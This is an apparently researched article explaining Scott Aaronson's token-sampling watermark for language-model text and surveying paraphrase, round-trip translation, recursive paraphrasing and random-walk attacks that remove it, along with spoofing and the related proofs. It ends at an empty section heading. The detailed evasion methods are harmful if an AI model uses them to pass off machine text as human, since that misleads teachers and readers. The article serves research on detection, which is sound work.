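# Paraphrase Attacks on Scott Aaronson's Watermark for AI-Generated Text

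## How Aaronson's watermark works and why rewriting removes it

A watermark for AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. It is too faint for a reader to notice, but the model's operator can use it to recognise the text later. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised such a scheme in the autumn of 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. In a paraphrase attack, someone uses a second language model to restate the watermarked text in different words, which keeps the meaning but weakens or removes the watermark. Machine translation has the same effect.

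Aaronson wanted to make it harder to pass off a model's output as human work. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he posted on his blog in November 2022, he gave term papers, mass-produced propaganda and impersonation as examples, and observed that most misuses he could think of depend on hiding the model's involvement. He considered two alternatives to a watermark. The operator could store everything the model writes and check suspect texts against it, but the results might reveal what other people had used the model for. Or someone could train a classifier to tell machine prose from human prose. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in April 2023 that language models are built to predict what a person would write, so the classifier's task gets harder as the models improve.

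Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. Public knowledge of it comes from that lecture, the interview with Filan (episode 20 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research), later talks such as the one at Berkeley's Simons Institute that he linked to in *Palate cleanser* in August 2023, and other researchers who wrote out the proofs. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), he explained that by the time he sat down to write the paper, the field had already absorbed the idea and moved beyond it.

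### Sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT's vocabulary in 2022 had about 100,000 tokens. The neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Separate, much simpler software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Because the picks are random, the same prompt usually produces a different answer each time.

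A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one, so the choice is no longer random. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance.

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at a given step. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one token is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. In Aaronson's example of a step with almost no entropy, GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99% after "The ball rolls down the". A request for the first 200 prime numbers leaves hardly any choice throughout the answer, except perhaps in the spacing. A watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can embed almost no signal in such text. Lattimore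 (2026) notes in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, a Google DeepMind paper, that such watermarking is impossible when there is no entropy.

### How the key picks a token

Aaronson's scheme leaves the network unchanged and replaces only the random draw at each step. It uses a pseudorandom function, which turns an input and a secret key into a number. The same input and key always produce the same number, but it looks random to anyone without the key.

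1. The network computes the probability pᵢ of each candidate token i.
2. For each candidate, the software takes the last few tokens of the text with the candidate added at the end. Such a run of n consecutive tokens is an n-gram; Aaronson's prototype used n = 5, so four tokens of context and the candidate. The pseudorandom function turns the n-gram and the key into a number rᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The software picks the token for which rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is largest.

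The exponent makes improbable tokens less likely to be chosen. Suppose "big" has probability 0.9 and "large" has 0.1, and the function gives "big" the number 0.6, which becomes 0.567 when raised to the power 1/0.9. The number for "large" is raised to the tenth power, so "large" is chosen if its number is 0.95, which becomes 0.599, but not if it is 0.94, which becomes 0.539.

Over many steps, "large" is chosen a tenth of the time. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniformly random between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ) follows the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. Dividing by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event of rate pᵢ. The chance that a given token's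 event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are probabilities and sum to 1, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ. Someone without the key cannot tell the rᵢ from true random numbers, so to them the output looks like ordinary sampling.

This rule is mathematically the same as the Gumbel-max trick, a standard sampling method, so later papers call the scheme the Gumbel watermark. Aaronson's scheme leaves the token probabilities unchanged, while some other watermarks alter them, such as the green-list watermark of 2023, which makes a keyed subset of tokens more likely.

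### Detection

The detector needs the text and the key. For every token, it takes the n-gram ending there, recomputes r and adds ln(1/(1 − r)) to a running total. An r of 0.5 adds 0.69 and an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. Because r depends only on the n-gram and the key, the sum doesn't use the prompt or the model's probabilities. This matters when a student pastes in an answer without the question. In 2026, a reader of Aaronson's blog asked how detection could work once a user had dropped the prompt and the opening lines, since the model would then assign different probabilities to everything that followed. Aaronson replied that this was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved.

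In ordinary text the words have no connection with the key, so r is uniformly random and each token adds 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 1. Watermarked text scores higher because the sampling rule tends to select tokens with a large r. If k tokens are equally likely, their exponents are equal, so the rule selects the token with the largest r, which also has the largest ln(1/(1 − r)). Each of the k values of ln(1/(1 − r)) behaves like an exponential waiting time with mean 1, and the selected token's score is the longest of them. With k events pending, the first arrives after 1/k on average, the next after a further 1/(k − 1), and so on to the last, which takes a further 1. The expected score per token is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the k-th harmonic number, H(k).

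Fernandez and colleagues prove that, in general, a chosen token of probability p has an expected score of H(1/p), where H is the harmonic number extended to values between the integers. A token that was certain to be chosen scores H(1) = 1 on average, no more than ordinary text. The expected score rises to 1.5 for one of two equally likely tokens, 2.08 for one of four, and 5.19 for a token that had one chance in a hundred.

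How much text the detector needs follows from a contest between signal and noise. The excess over ordinary text grows in proportion to the number of tokens and to the entropy per token, while random fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Aaronson's theorem, as he stated it to Filan, is that the number of tokens needed grows as

log(1/α) / δ²,

where α is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer and δ is the average entropy per token. Confidence is cheap by this formula, since going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length. Low entropy is expensive: half the entropy means four times the text. The engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype at OpenAI, and by November 2022 Aaronson could report that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

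Lattimore improves on Aaronson's detector by replacing the logarithm with a different function of r, and proves that the resulting test is close to optimal among methods that do not use the model, assuming the probabilities at successive steps are drawn independently from one distribution. The gain is largest in predictable text. When one token is nearly certain and a single alternative has a small probability β, the length of text needed for detection grows roughly as 1/β, compared with roughly 1/β² in Aaronson's bound.

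The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, also has an exact formula, but it assumes that no n-gram repeats within a text. Fernandez and colleagues measured the rate on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each and found more false positives than the usual statistical test predicts. One cause was repetition. A bulleted list, for example, repeats the same few tokens, and each repeat adds the same score again. When they used the exact formula and counted each distinct n-gram only once, the measured rates matched the predicted ones.

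### What "no loss of quality" means

Aaronson told Filan that the scheme does not reduce the quality of the text. The proof above shows that this is true on average over all possible keys, but an operator uses only one, and once the key is fixed, the draw is no longer random. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermarking paper from Meta, point out that the same prompt then always gives the same answer, and that a repeated context can lock the model into a loop, because the function returns the same numbers each time. They add that such repeats are rare once the context is three tokens or longer.

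This is probably the best way to read an objection that otherwise seems to contradict the mathematics. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) says that Aaronson's watermark systematically biases a model's outputs, noticeably for some prompts. The effect can be strong. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 16 Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond*, describes a class exercise in which students applied the scheme to a model that generates DNA sequences. One correct implementation produced only four different sequences, and another produced the same sequence over and over.

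Any loss of quality in a single answer is hard to detect. Fernandez and colleagues ran LLaMA models of three sizes on six benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming, and the watermark moved the average score by no more than 0.1 points at any size. The main drawback is reduced variety, and operators can restore some of it by accepting a weaker signal. Aaronson suggested mixing watermarked steps with truly random ones. If half the steps are random, the excess score halves and the detector needs about four times as much text. Sander and colleagues instead switch at random between two keys.

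### What editing does to the score

The watermark is carried by n-grams, so how much of it survives an edit depends on how many n-grams the edit leaves intact. With n = 5, replacing one word (taken here as one token) spoils five n-grams, the one that ends in that word and the four that follow. Inserting a word spoils the next four. A 20-token sentence moved elsewhere loses only the four n-grams that reach back into the sentence before it, and keeps 16. A spoiled n-gram gets a fresh r and scores 1 on average, like any human-written token, so edits dilute the signal without cancelling it.

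As an idealised example, suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, which doesn't happen in real text. A watermarked passage of 100 tokens would score about 150. Ordinary text of that length scores about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the watermarked passage stands out by five standard deviations. Ordinary scores have a fatter tail than a bell curve, so a passage without the watermark would reach 150 about six times in a million.

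Now let an editor replace each token independently with probability 0.2. A 5-gram survives only if all five of its tokens do, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The average excess per token falls from 0.5 to 0.16, and to get back to five standard deviations the detector needs about 930 tokens. If the editor replaces half the tokens, a 5-gram survives with probability 0.03 and the detector needs about 102,000 tokens, the length of a novel. The general rule in this idealisation is 100 divided by the square of the survival probability:

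| Length of n-gram | Nothing replaced | 20% of tokens replaced | 50% of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 100 tokens | 240 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
| n = 5 | 100 tokens | 930 tokens | 102,000 tokens |
| n = 10 | 100 tokens | 8,700 tokens | 105 million tokens |

Scattered replacements damage the watermark more than consecutive ones, because each isolated change spoils up to five n-grams. Changing 20 tokens far apart would spoil 100 n-grams, while rewriting 20 consecutive tokens spoils 24. People tend to edit in patches, so the table overstates the damage from a student who reworks only one paragraph.

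A smaller n helps the watermark survive edits, but it has drawbacks. With n = 1 the numbers r never change, so the model would favour the same set of words in every answer, which a careful reader might notice. A larger n makes the favoured words change constantly and, as Wang notes, brings the variety of the output closer to that of the unwatermarked model. However, Filan remarked that an n of 500 would make it impossible to recognise a snippet of 20 tokens. Aaronson's rule of thumb was to guess how densely people will edit. If they may change one word in every K, n should be as large as possible while staying below K. When the changes come at regular intervals, the share of n-grams that survive is (K − n)/K. For n = 5, that is half when K = 10 and zero when K = 5.

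Fernandez and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small chatbot model, with the detector set to flag one human text in 100,000. When they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the detection rate (the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags) fell from 71% to 6% with four tokens of context, as in Aaronson's prototype, and from 66% to 20% with one token. The shorter context helped, but the detector still missed 80% of the altered answers, which gave it only about 150 tokens each to score. The model also repeated itself more at the shortest context settings.

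### Rewriting

Unlike an edit, a full rewrite can replace every n-gram in the text. A translation does so, apart from a stray name or quotation. The r values that the detector recomputes then have no relation to those used to choose the original tokens, so the expected score is 1 per token, and neither a longer sample nor a better statistical test helps. A paraphrase in the same language falls between a light edit and a translation, depending on how much of the wording the second model keeps. Researchers began to measure this in 2023.

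Paraphrasing can remove the watermark without breaking the cryptography. The pseudorandom function hides the signal from people without the key, but they don't need to see the signal to remove it. The scheme reduces quality so little because it acts only on choices between wordings that are about equally good. When a second model restates the same content, it makes those choices again with its own random numbers.

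In his November 2022 lecture, before ChatGPT's release, Aaronson said the watermark could "be defeated with enough effort". If someone used another AI to paraphrase GPT's output, he conceded, "we're not going to be able to detect that." He said the signal would survive inserting or deleting a few words or rearranging some sentences, because it is a sum over n-grams.

In the April 2023 interview, he made the same distinction and added an example. A student could ask GPT for a term paper in French and run it through Google Translate, and the resulting English text would share nothing with the watermarked text. He did not know how to defend against that, or against paraphrasing by a weaker model than the one that wrote the original. Weaker models matter in practice because restating an essay is easier than writing one, and a company that watermarks its best model cannot count on every weaker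 model that can paraphrase being watermarked too.

The only solution Aaronson could see was to watermark "at the conceptual level", with a style or pattern of ideas that survives translation. He was unsure whether this was desirable, because it might restrict the model to one way of writing. By 2026 he was more hopeful about semantic watermarks, which tie the signal to a text's meaning as well as its exact tokens, and thought they would make removal much harder. He still listed removal by translation or paraphrase as the central technical drawback of his own scheme and its descendants, which Google and Anthropic had by then put into use.

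## Experiments that rewrite watermarked text

The two March 2023 papers that people cite against Aaronson's watermark tested attacks on a different one, the green-list watermark that John Kirchenbauer and co-authors at the University of Maryland had published that January. Aaronson had described his own scheme only in talks, and Stanford CRFM still listed it as ongoing unpublished work in July.

The green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities. At each step, a pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding token selects part of the vocabulary as the green list, and the software raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model picks them more often. The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 75 is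 four standard deviations above the average (z = 4). Ordinary text scores that high about three times in 100,000.

Both schemes put their signal in the exact tokens, so rewriting weakens both. Exact detection rates don't carry over from one to the other, because the schemes use different amounts of context. The original green-list watermark looks back one token and Aaronson's prototype looked back four, so changing one token disrupts the evidence from two tokens in a green-list text and five in one of Aaronson's. His prototype should therefore do worse under the same rewriting. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) compared context lengths for the green list and found that short contexts held up best when GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text. Longer contexts did badly with the simplest way of combining the context tokens, but better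 with methods that tolerate a change in part of the context. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, the green list also lets an operator strengthen the watermark by favouring green tokens more heavily, though this lowers the quality of the text somewhat.

### A purpose-built paraphraser

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases whole paragraphs. Its training data was 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels, which express the same content in different words. Users can choose how much DIPPER changes the wording and the order.

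The researchers had two language models, GPT2-XL and OPT-13B, write watermarked continuations of Wikipedia passages, 300 tokens each. They set the detector to flag 1% of human texts and passed each continuation through DIPPER once. The detection rate fell steadily as the rewriting got heavier:

| Rewriting by DIPPER | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% |
| Light | 97.1% | 96.2% |
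| Moderate | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Heavy | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Heavy, with content reordered | 57.2% | 52.8% |

Even in the worst case, the watermark detector caught more than half the texts, a better result than the paper's title suggests. Krishna and colleagues judged the watermark the most resilient of the five detectors they attacked. DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of machine writing and needs no watermark, had its detection rate fall from 70.3% to 4.6% on the GPT2-XL texts. The rewriting also seems to have preserved the meaning. About 94% of the most heavily rewritten texts were closer to their originals, by an automatic measure of similarity, than human paraphrases are on average. The researchers thought a false positive rate of 1% was probably too high for practical use, and a stricter threshold would lower every rate in the table.

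Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no watermark, called a retrieval detector. The provider stores every text its model produces, and the detector flags a suspect text if its similarity to the closest stored text exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, and usually enough of the vocabulary, for the search to find its source. With 15 million stored texts and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 97.3% of paraphrases when the database held imitations of Project Gutenberg books. When it held imitations of Wikipedia, the detector caught 80.4%, down from 90.0% with one million stored texts. That decline matters because, as Krishna and colleagues note, a popular service may answer millions of queries a day. The detector also needs about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

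Aaronson's privacy objection to stored logs applies to retrieval. In the AXRP (2023) interview, Filan wondered whether hashes, the scrambled fingerprints that websites store in place of passwords, could help. But a hash matches only an exact copy, and Aaronson expected people to make small changes. The detector would have to search for shared snippets, which starts to reveal how others had used the model. He still thought companies should log conversations for safety, so that investigators could establish the facts if someone used GPT to commit a crime. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the same privacy risk and add that retrieval cannot cover open models, which people can run without the provider.

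### Repeated paraphrasing

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased each text and then paraphrased the result, for up to five rounds. In the revised version of their paper, this cut the detection rate for 300-token texts with a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

The first rounds of paraphrasing caused much of the drop in detection. For texts from OPT-13B, one round with DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small general-purpose chat model, lowered it to 54.6%. Two rounds brought it below 50% in every setting. Detection was worst for short texts of 50 or 100 tokens, where the detector did about as well as guessing after the full attack. When the attacker could also use the detector, the rate for 300-token texts from a smaller model fell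 to 4.0%, which gives operators a reason to restrict access to their detectors.

The retrieval detector still recognised almost every text after one round of paraphrasing, consistent with Krishna and colleagues' findings. After five rounds, its detection rate had dropped from 100% to below 60%.

Paid raters compared the paraphrases with the originals on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over all rounds, 70% of DIPPER's versions and 83% of LLaMA's scored 4 or 5 for preserving the content. For grammar and text quality, the shares were 89% and 88%. (The paper's introduction gives 77% for content, which matches the table only for DIPPER's second round.) These averages make the attack look better than it was, because detection rates were lowest in the later rounds, and in DIPPER's fifth round only 61% scored 4 or 5 for content. The basic facts survived better. After DIPPER had paraphrased a set of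 reference passages five times, a question-answering model still got 95.5% of its questions about them right, compared with 97% before. A spammer could probably accept such losses, but a student handing in an essay might have to repair some sentences by hand.

Sadasivan and colleagues also demonstrated spoofing, in which text that a model did not write passes as its output. They queried a watermarked model a million times and learned enough about its green lists to help a person write text that the detector accepted as watermarked. The retrieval detector was even easier to fool, because once the model had paraphrased a person's essay, the stored paraphrase made the original look machine-written.

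### Detection in longer texts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied in June 2023. They argued that a paraphrase rarely replaces everything. Long words and set phrases tend to survive, along with some of the original n-grams, so the rewritten text keeps a slight excess of green tokens, which is enough for detection if the text is long enough. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and each token is 1 + ε times as likely to be green as in ordinary text, their formula implies that the detector reaches z = 4 after about 48/ε² tokens. The detector therefore needs about 190 tokens if rewriting leaves 37.5% of them green instead of the usual 25%, and 4,800 if it leaves 27.5%.

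One experiment used GPT-3.5 and a moderate setting of DIPPER to paraphrase watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B. Most results were reported as AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600.

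These figures look much better than those of Krishna and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable, because AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a large share of human writers. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss most watermarked texts at a threshold strict enough for accusing a student. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues recommended using a fixed, low false positive rate. The GPT-3.5 result at 600 tokens also rests on little evidence. The model tended to summarise, shortening 600-token texts to about 300 tokens on average, so few of its paraphrases were long enough to contribute.

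In an experiment from the same paper, fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to try to remove the watermark, and the best could win a $100 gift certificate. They weakened the signal more than either machine paraphraser did, but the detector still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 500 words, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. It needed only about 250 tokens for two of the students, while another, a strong paraphraser, had not submitted enough text for a detection.

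Several choices in this experiment favoured the watermark. The researchers doubled the bias towards green tokens because their chat model, Vicuna, writes more predictably than its base model and so takes a weaker watermark. At that strength, readers preferred the unwatermarked answer in 62% of comparisons. The researchers also used only 60 of 2,758 candidate passages, all with original scores above z = 9, which was reasonable because a weak watermark would leave little to remove. Finally, they pooled each writer's passages before counting tokens, so the 800 tokens came from several answers by one person. This resembles the output of a spam account more than a single piece of homework.

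The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect as long as some of the original wording survives, and each further round of paraphrasing leaves less of it. A watermarked term paper that someone has paraphrased once may well be long enough to catch, but a product review or an email usually won't be.

### Tests of Aaronson's own scheme

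*MarkMyWords* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) compares Aaronson's scheme with the green-list watermark and two others on the same tests. The researchers used Llama 2 to generate 296 book reports, short stories and fake news articles, altered a third of them in various ways, and set the detector to a false positive rate of 2%. Their version of Aaronson's scheme used three tokens of context, one fewer than his prototype.

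Piet and colleagues found that paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed the watermark at least 60% of the time, both for Aaronson's scheme and for the green-list watermark, the two best performers. This did not surprise them, since they had chosen settings that allow detection from few tokens rather than settings that resist tampering. They also found that using more context tokens made the watermark less robust, and that quality stopped improving beyond three. They recommend one to three, so the four in Aaronson's prototype would be slightly too many.

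Before any rewriting, the ranking of the watermarks depended on temperature. At temperatures up to 0.7, which Piet and colleagues consider the most common in practice, the green-list watermark needed the least text for detection, with a median of about 60 tokens. Aaronson's scheme was slightly ahead at temperature 1, where it can use the greater randomness in the model's choice of tokens.

Translation did less damage to the watermark than paraphrasing in these tests. When Piet and colleagues translated the texts into Russian and back, the watermark disappeared in fewer than 20% of cases at all but one temperature. This doesn't contradict Aaronson's warning about translation, because the student in his example translates the watermarked text only once and hands it in in the new language. Translating back often restores the original words.

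*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024), which also tests Aaronson's scheme against a paraphraser, points out that his score ignores the length of the text. A long human text can therefore outscore a short watermarked one, so a single threshold works poorly for texts of different lengths. Paraphrasers often shorten what they rewrite, so a test that doesn't account for length can misstate how much of the watermark survived.

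Stanford CRFM proposed a watermark closely related to Aaronson's. It picks tokens by the same rule but takes its random numbers from a long fixed list instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. The detector looks for the stretch of the list that best fits the text, allowing for insertions and deletions. Changing a word therefore affects only that word's evidence of the watermark.

With the base models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough for detection at a false positive rate of 1%, even after random edits to between 40% and 50% of the tokens. Edits on that scale would leave very few of Aaronson's 5-grams intact. After translation into French or Russian and back, 50 tokens were enough. The results were much weaker for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers have less entropy. Only about a quarter of its responses, with a median length of around 100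 tokens, were detectable, and paraphrasing weakened the watermark further. The search also takes longer as the fixed list grows, and Piet and colleagues found that schemes with a fixed list need 20 to 200 more tokens for detection than schemes that use the preceding text.

The Alpaca result is a reason for caution about the other experiments. GPT2-XL, OPT and LLaMA-7B are base models, which continue a text, while most people use models trained to answer questions. If models of the second kind write more predictably, their watermarks start out weaker, and less rewriting is needed to make them undetectable.

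### SynthID-Text and the 2026 benchmarks

Tests of Google's SynthID-Text are also relevant to Aaronson's scheme, because he calls Google's method "extremely similar" to what he proposed in *Theory and AI Alignment*. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) used 100 writing prompts to generate texts with SynthID-Text and with a variant of the green-list watermark that uses the same green list throughout. They then changed individual words in the texts, translated them into another language and back, or paraphrased them.

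The most effective paraphraser "succeeded" against the green-list variant in 23% of cases and against SynthID-Text in 14%. Round-trip translation succeeded against the green-list variant in 4% to 5% of cases and against SynthID-Text in 2% to 3%.

These numbers are low because Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell below the level expected of unwatermarked text, which is z = 0 for the green-list variant. An attacker doesn't need to get that far, because detectors commonly flag a text only above about z = 4. The best paraphraser lowered the average score from 8.43 to 0.93, and none of its texts scored above 3.54, so a detector using the common threshold would have missed them all. Round-trip translation left the average above 6, so most translated texts would probably still have been caught. The 14% for SynthID-Text understates evasion for the same reason, by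 an amount that depends on the operator's threshold.

A trace of the green-list watermark survived the best paraphraser. Unwatermarked texts scored an average of −0.52, about 1.5 below the paraphrased ones. This difference is too small to identify a single text as watermarked, but it is consistent with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' argument that evidence can accumulate over a large body of writing.

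Removal rates also mean little without a measure of text quality, because they include texts that the attack has made too poor to use. In the tests by Ng and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms multiplied grammatical errors in the green-list texts by nine but pushed only 1% of the texts below zero. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack that removed the most watermarks did worse than ordinary rewriting by a language model when the result also had to pass an automatic quality check.

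## What can be proved about removing a watermark

Experiments cover only the watermarks and paraphrasers tested, while a theorem can cover every watermark, or every edit of a certain kind. But a theorem's assumptions may not hold for real text. Some theorems in this field rule out reliable detection and others guarantee it. Both can be true because their assumptions about what an attacker may change differ.

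### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a bound that applies to any detector of AI-generated text. The bound depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text and human text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that the model writes a text in the set and the probability that a person does. If those probabilities are 30% for the model and 20% for a person on the set where they differ most, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 when they never produce the same text.

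A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. The curve cannot rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, and the area under those two limits gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.1 limits the AUC to 0.595, little better than guessing, and a distance of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. At a strict threshold with a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches only 11% of machine texts at a distance of 0.1 and 51% at a distance of 0.5.

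Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as models get better at imitating people, or one group of writers. Their evidence comes from simulated data and from estimates of the distance, which is hard to measure exactly from a finite sample of text.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the distance grows with the amount of text. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for a single post, and an account publishes 1,000 independent posts, all from the same source. A detector that counts how many of the posts fall in the set where the two sources differ most can keep both its error rates below 1%. Krishna and colleagues pointed out that the bound doesn't affect their retrieval detector, which doesn't need machine prose to differ from human prose.

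A watermark avoids the bound in another way, because anyone who holds its key can tell the two distributions apart. In the idealised 100-token example above, about half of the watermarked texts score above 150, but only about six in a million ordinary texts do. The distance is therefore at least about 0.5 for the key's holder, even if the model writes exactly like a person. A full rewrite by a second model removes this separation, so the detector can use only whatever difference remains between that model's prose and human prose, and the bound applies in full.

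### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without making the text much worse. The attacker in the theorem has no key, doesn't know which scheme the operator uses, and has only models weaker than the watermarked one. (Someone with an equally good unwatermarked model could simply ask it for a fresh answer.)

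"Worse" means that the text answers the prompt less well. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, since a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The theorem therefore covers much more than paraphrasing.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the theorem, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) defend this with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is easier than writing one. They add that a judge only has to answer yes or no, or give a number. Such answers have too little entropy to carry a watermark, so the attacker could even use a watermarked model as the judge.

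The second assumption is that the attacker can make random changes to a text, each with some minimum chance of preserving its quality, and that a series of such changes can turn any good answer into any other good one. The changes can be small, and most of them may fail to preserve quality.

The attacker repeatedly changes the text, keeping each change only if the result is still good enough. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. If every good answer is reachable from every other, and the walk doesn't move in a fixed cycle, the probability of ending at a given text eventually depends only on which changes are available, not on the starting text. Neither the changes nor the quality check uses the key, so the final text is independent of it, and the detector flags that text no more often than its false positive rate allows. A useful watermark needs a low false positive rate,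 so its detector will rarely flag the attacker's text.

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's position barely depends on where it started. The number of changes the attack attempts is proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. In the simplest version of the theorem, which covers only starting texts of at least median quality, a watermark with a 10% false positive rate fails about 45% of the time. If the assumptions also hold for worse texts, the figure approaches 90%.

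Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 200-token news texts from Llama 2. The average score fell from z = 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 3.5 to 0.7 for Stanford CRFM's. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, rated the originals only slightly better, by 0.09 and 0.07 on a scale where 1 would mean a strong preference every time. The green-list average ended just below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%, so a detector using that threshold would probably still have flagged many of the texts, but one with a threshold of z = 4 would have missed most of them.

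### Can the walk get there?

In August 2026, readers of Aaronson's blog raised two objections to the theorem. Alex Selby doubted that small changes connect all the good answers. He wrote that there may be equally good versions of a text that require a complete rewrite and that a series of local changes would never reach. DavidM had the same doubt and added that the mixing time might be proportional to the number of good answers, which is usually astronomical. He questioned whether an attack that may take so long should be called "efficient".

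Zhang and colleagues discuss a version of the first problem. Some good texts might be unreachable because the model would almost never write them, and the proof can handle this by weighting each text by its probability under the model. Weighting doesn't help if two large groups of likely answers have no path between them. Zhang and colleagues also argue that watermarking itself requires a large, connected set of good answers. But a watermark seems to need only a large set, because the model writes each answer from the beginning and never has to turn one finished answer into another.

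On the second problem, they give a standard upper bound for the mixing time, which is proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(πε)),

where π is the probability of the rarest text at the end of the walk, ε is how far from complete forgetting the attacker will accept, and g is a number below 1 that measures how slowly the walk forgets. The logarithm is manageable. Even if all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 tokens were good answers and equally likely, log(1/π) would be only about 2,300. The other factor has no such limit, because g can be extremely close to 1 if the walk tends to get stuck in one region. Zhang and colleagues assume that it mixes well and do not prove this for real text. They acknowledge that their attack is "not very efficient" and present its generality as the main advantage.

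Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions. To see whether the walk loses all trace of its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the altered text had come from. Llama 3.1 failed to settle only 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got all 53 right, so the altered texts clearly still carried traces of their originals. The best automatic judge agreed with human raters only about 77% of the time, and such errors accumulate over a long walk.

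Harel-Canada and colleagues also explain why good answers might form separate "islands". *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story, but changing one gradually into the other would produce muddled mixtures along the way. They suggest that larger changes, or brief drops in quality, might connect the islands.

Their attacks brought the watermark score into the normal range for unwatermarked text in 26% of cases. After human raters had compared samples of the results with the originals, the estimated share of all attacks that both removed the watermark and preserved quality was 10%. These averages cover seven ways of altering the text, some of them very weak, and a real attacker would choose a better one. The raters also saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack, so the individual figures are rough:

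| Watermark | Removed, average | Removed with quality preserved, average | Same, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |

Together, the two experiments show that many texts lost their watermark while their origin was still obvious. The proof requires the walk to continue until the text retains no trace of the original, but an attacker only needs to destroy the evidence of the key, which an ordinary paraphrase can do while keeping the content. Slow mixing therefore weakens the claim that *every* watermark must fail, but it offers little protection to watermarks that depend on exact tokens.

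Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Barak (2023), who co-authored the result, said in his talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* that weak watermarks can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues mention uses such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

### Codes that tolerate errors

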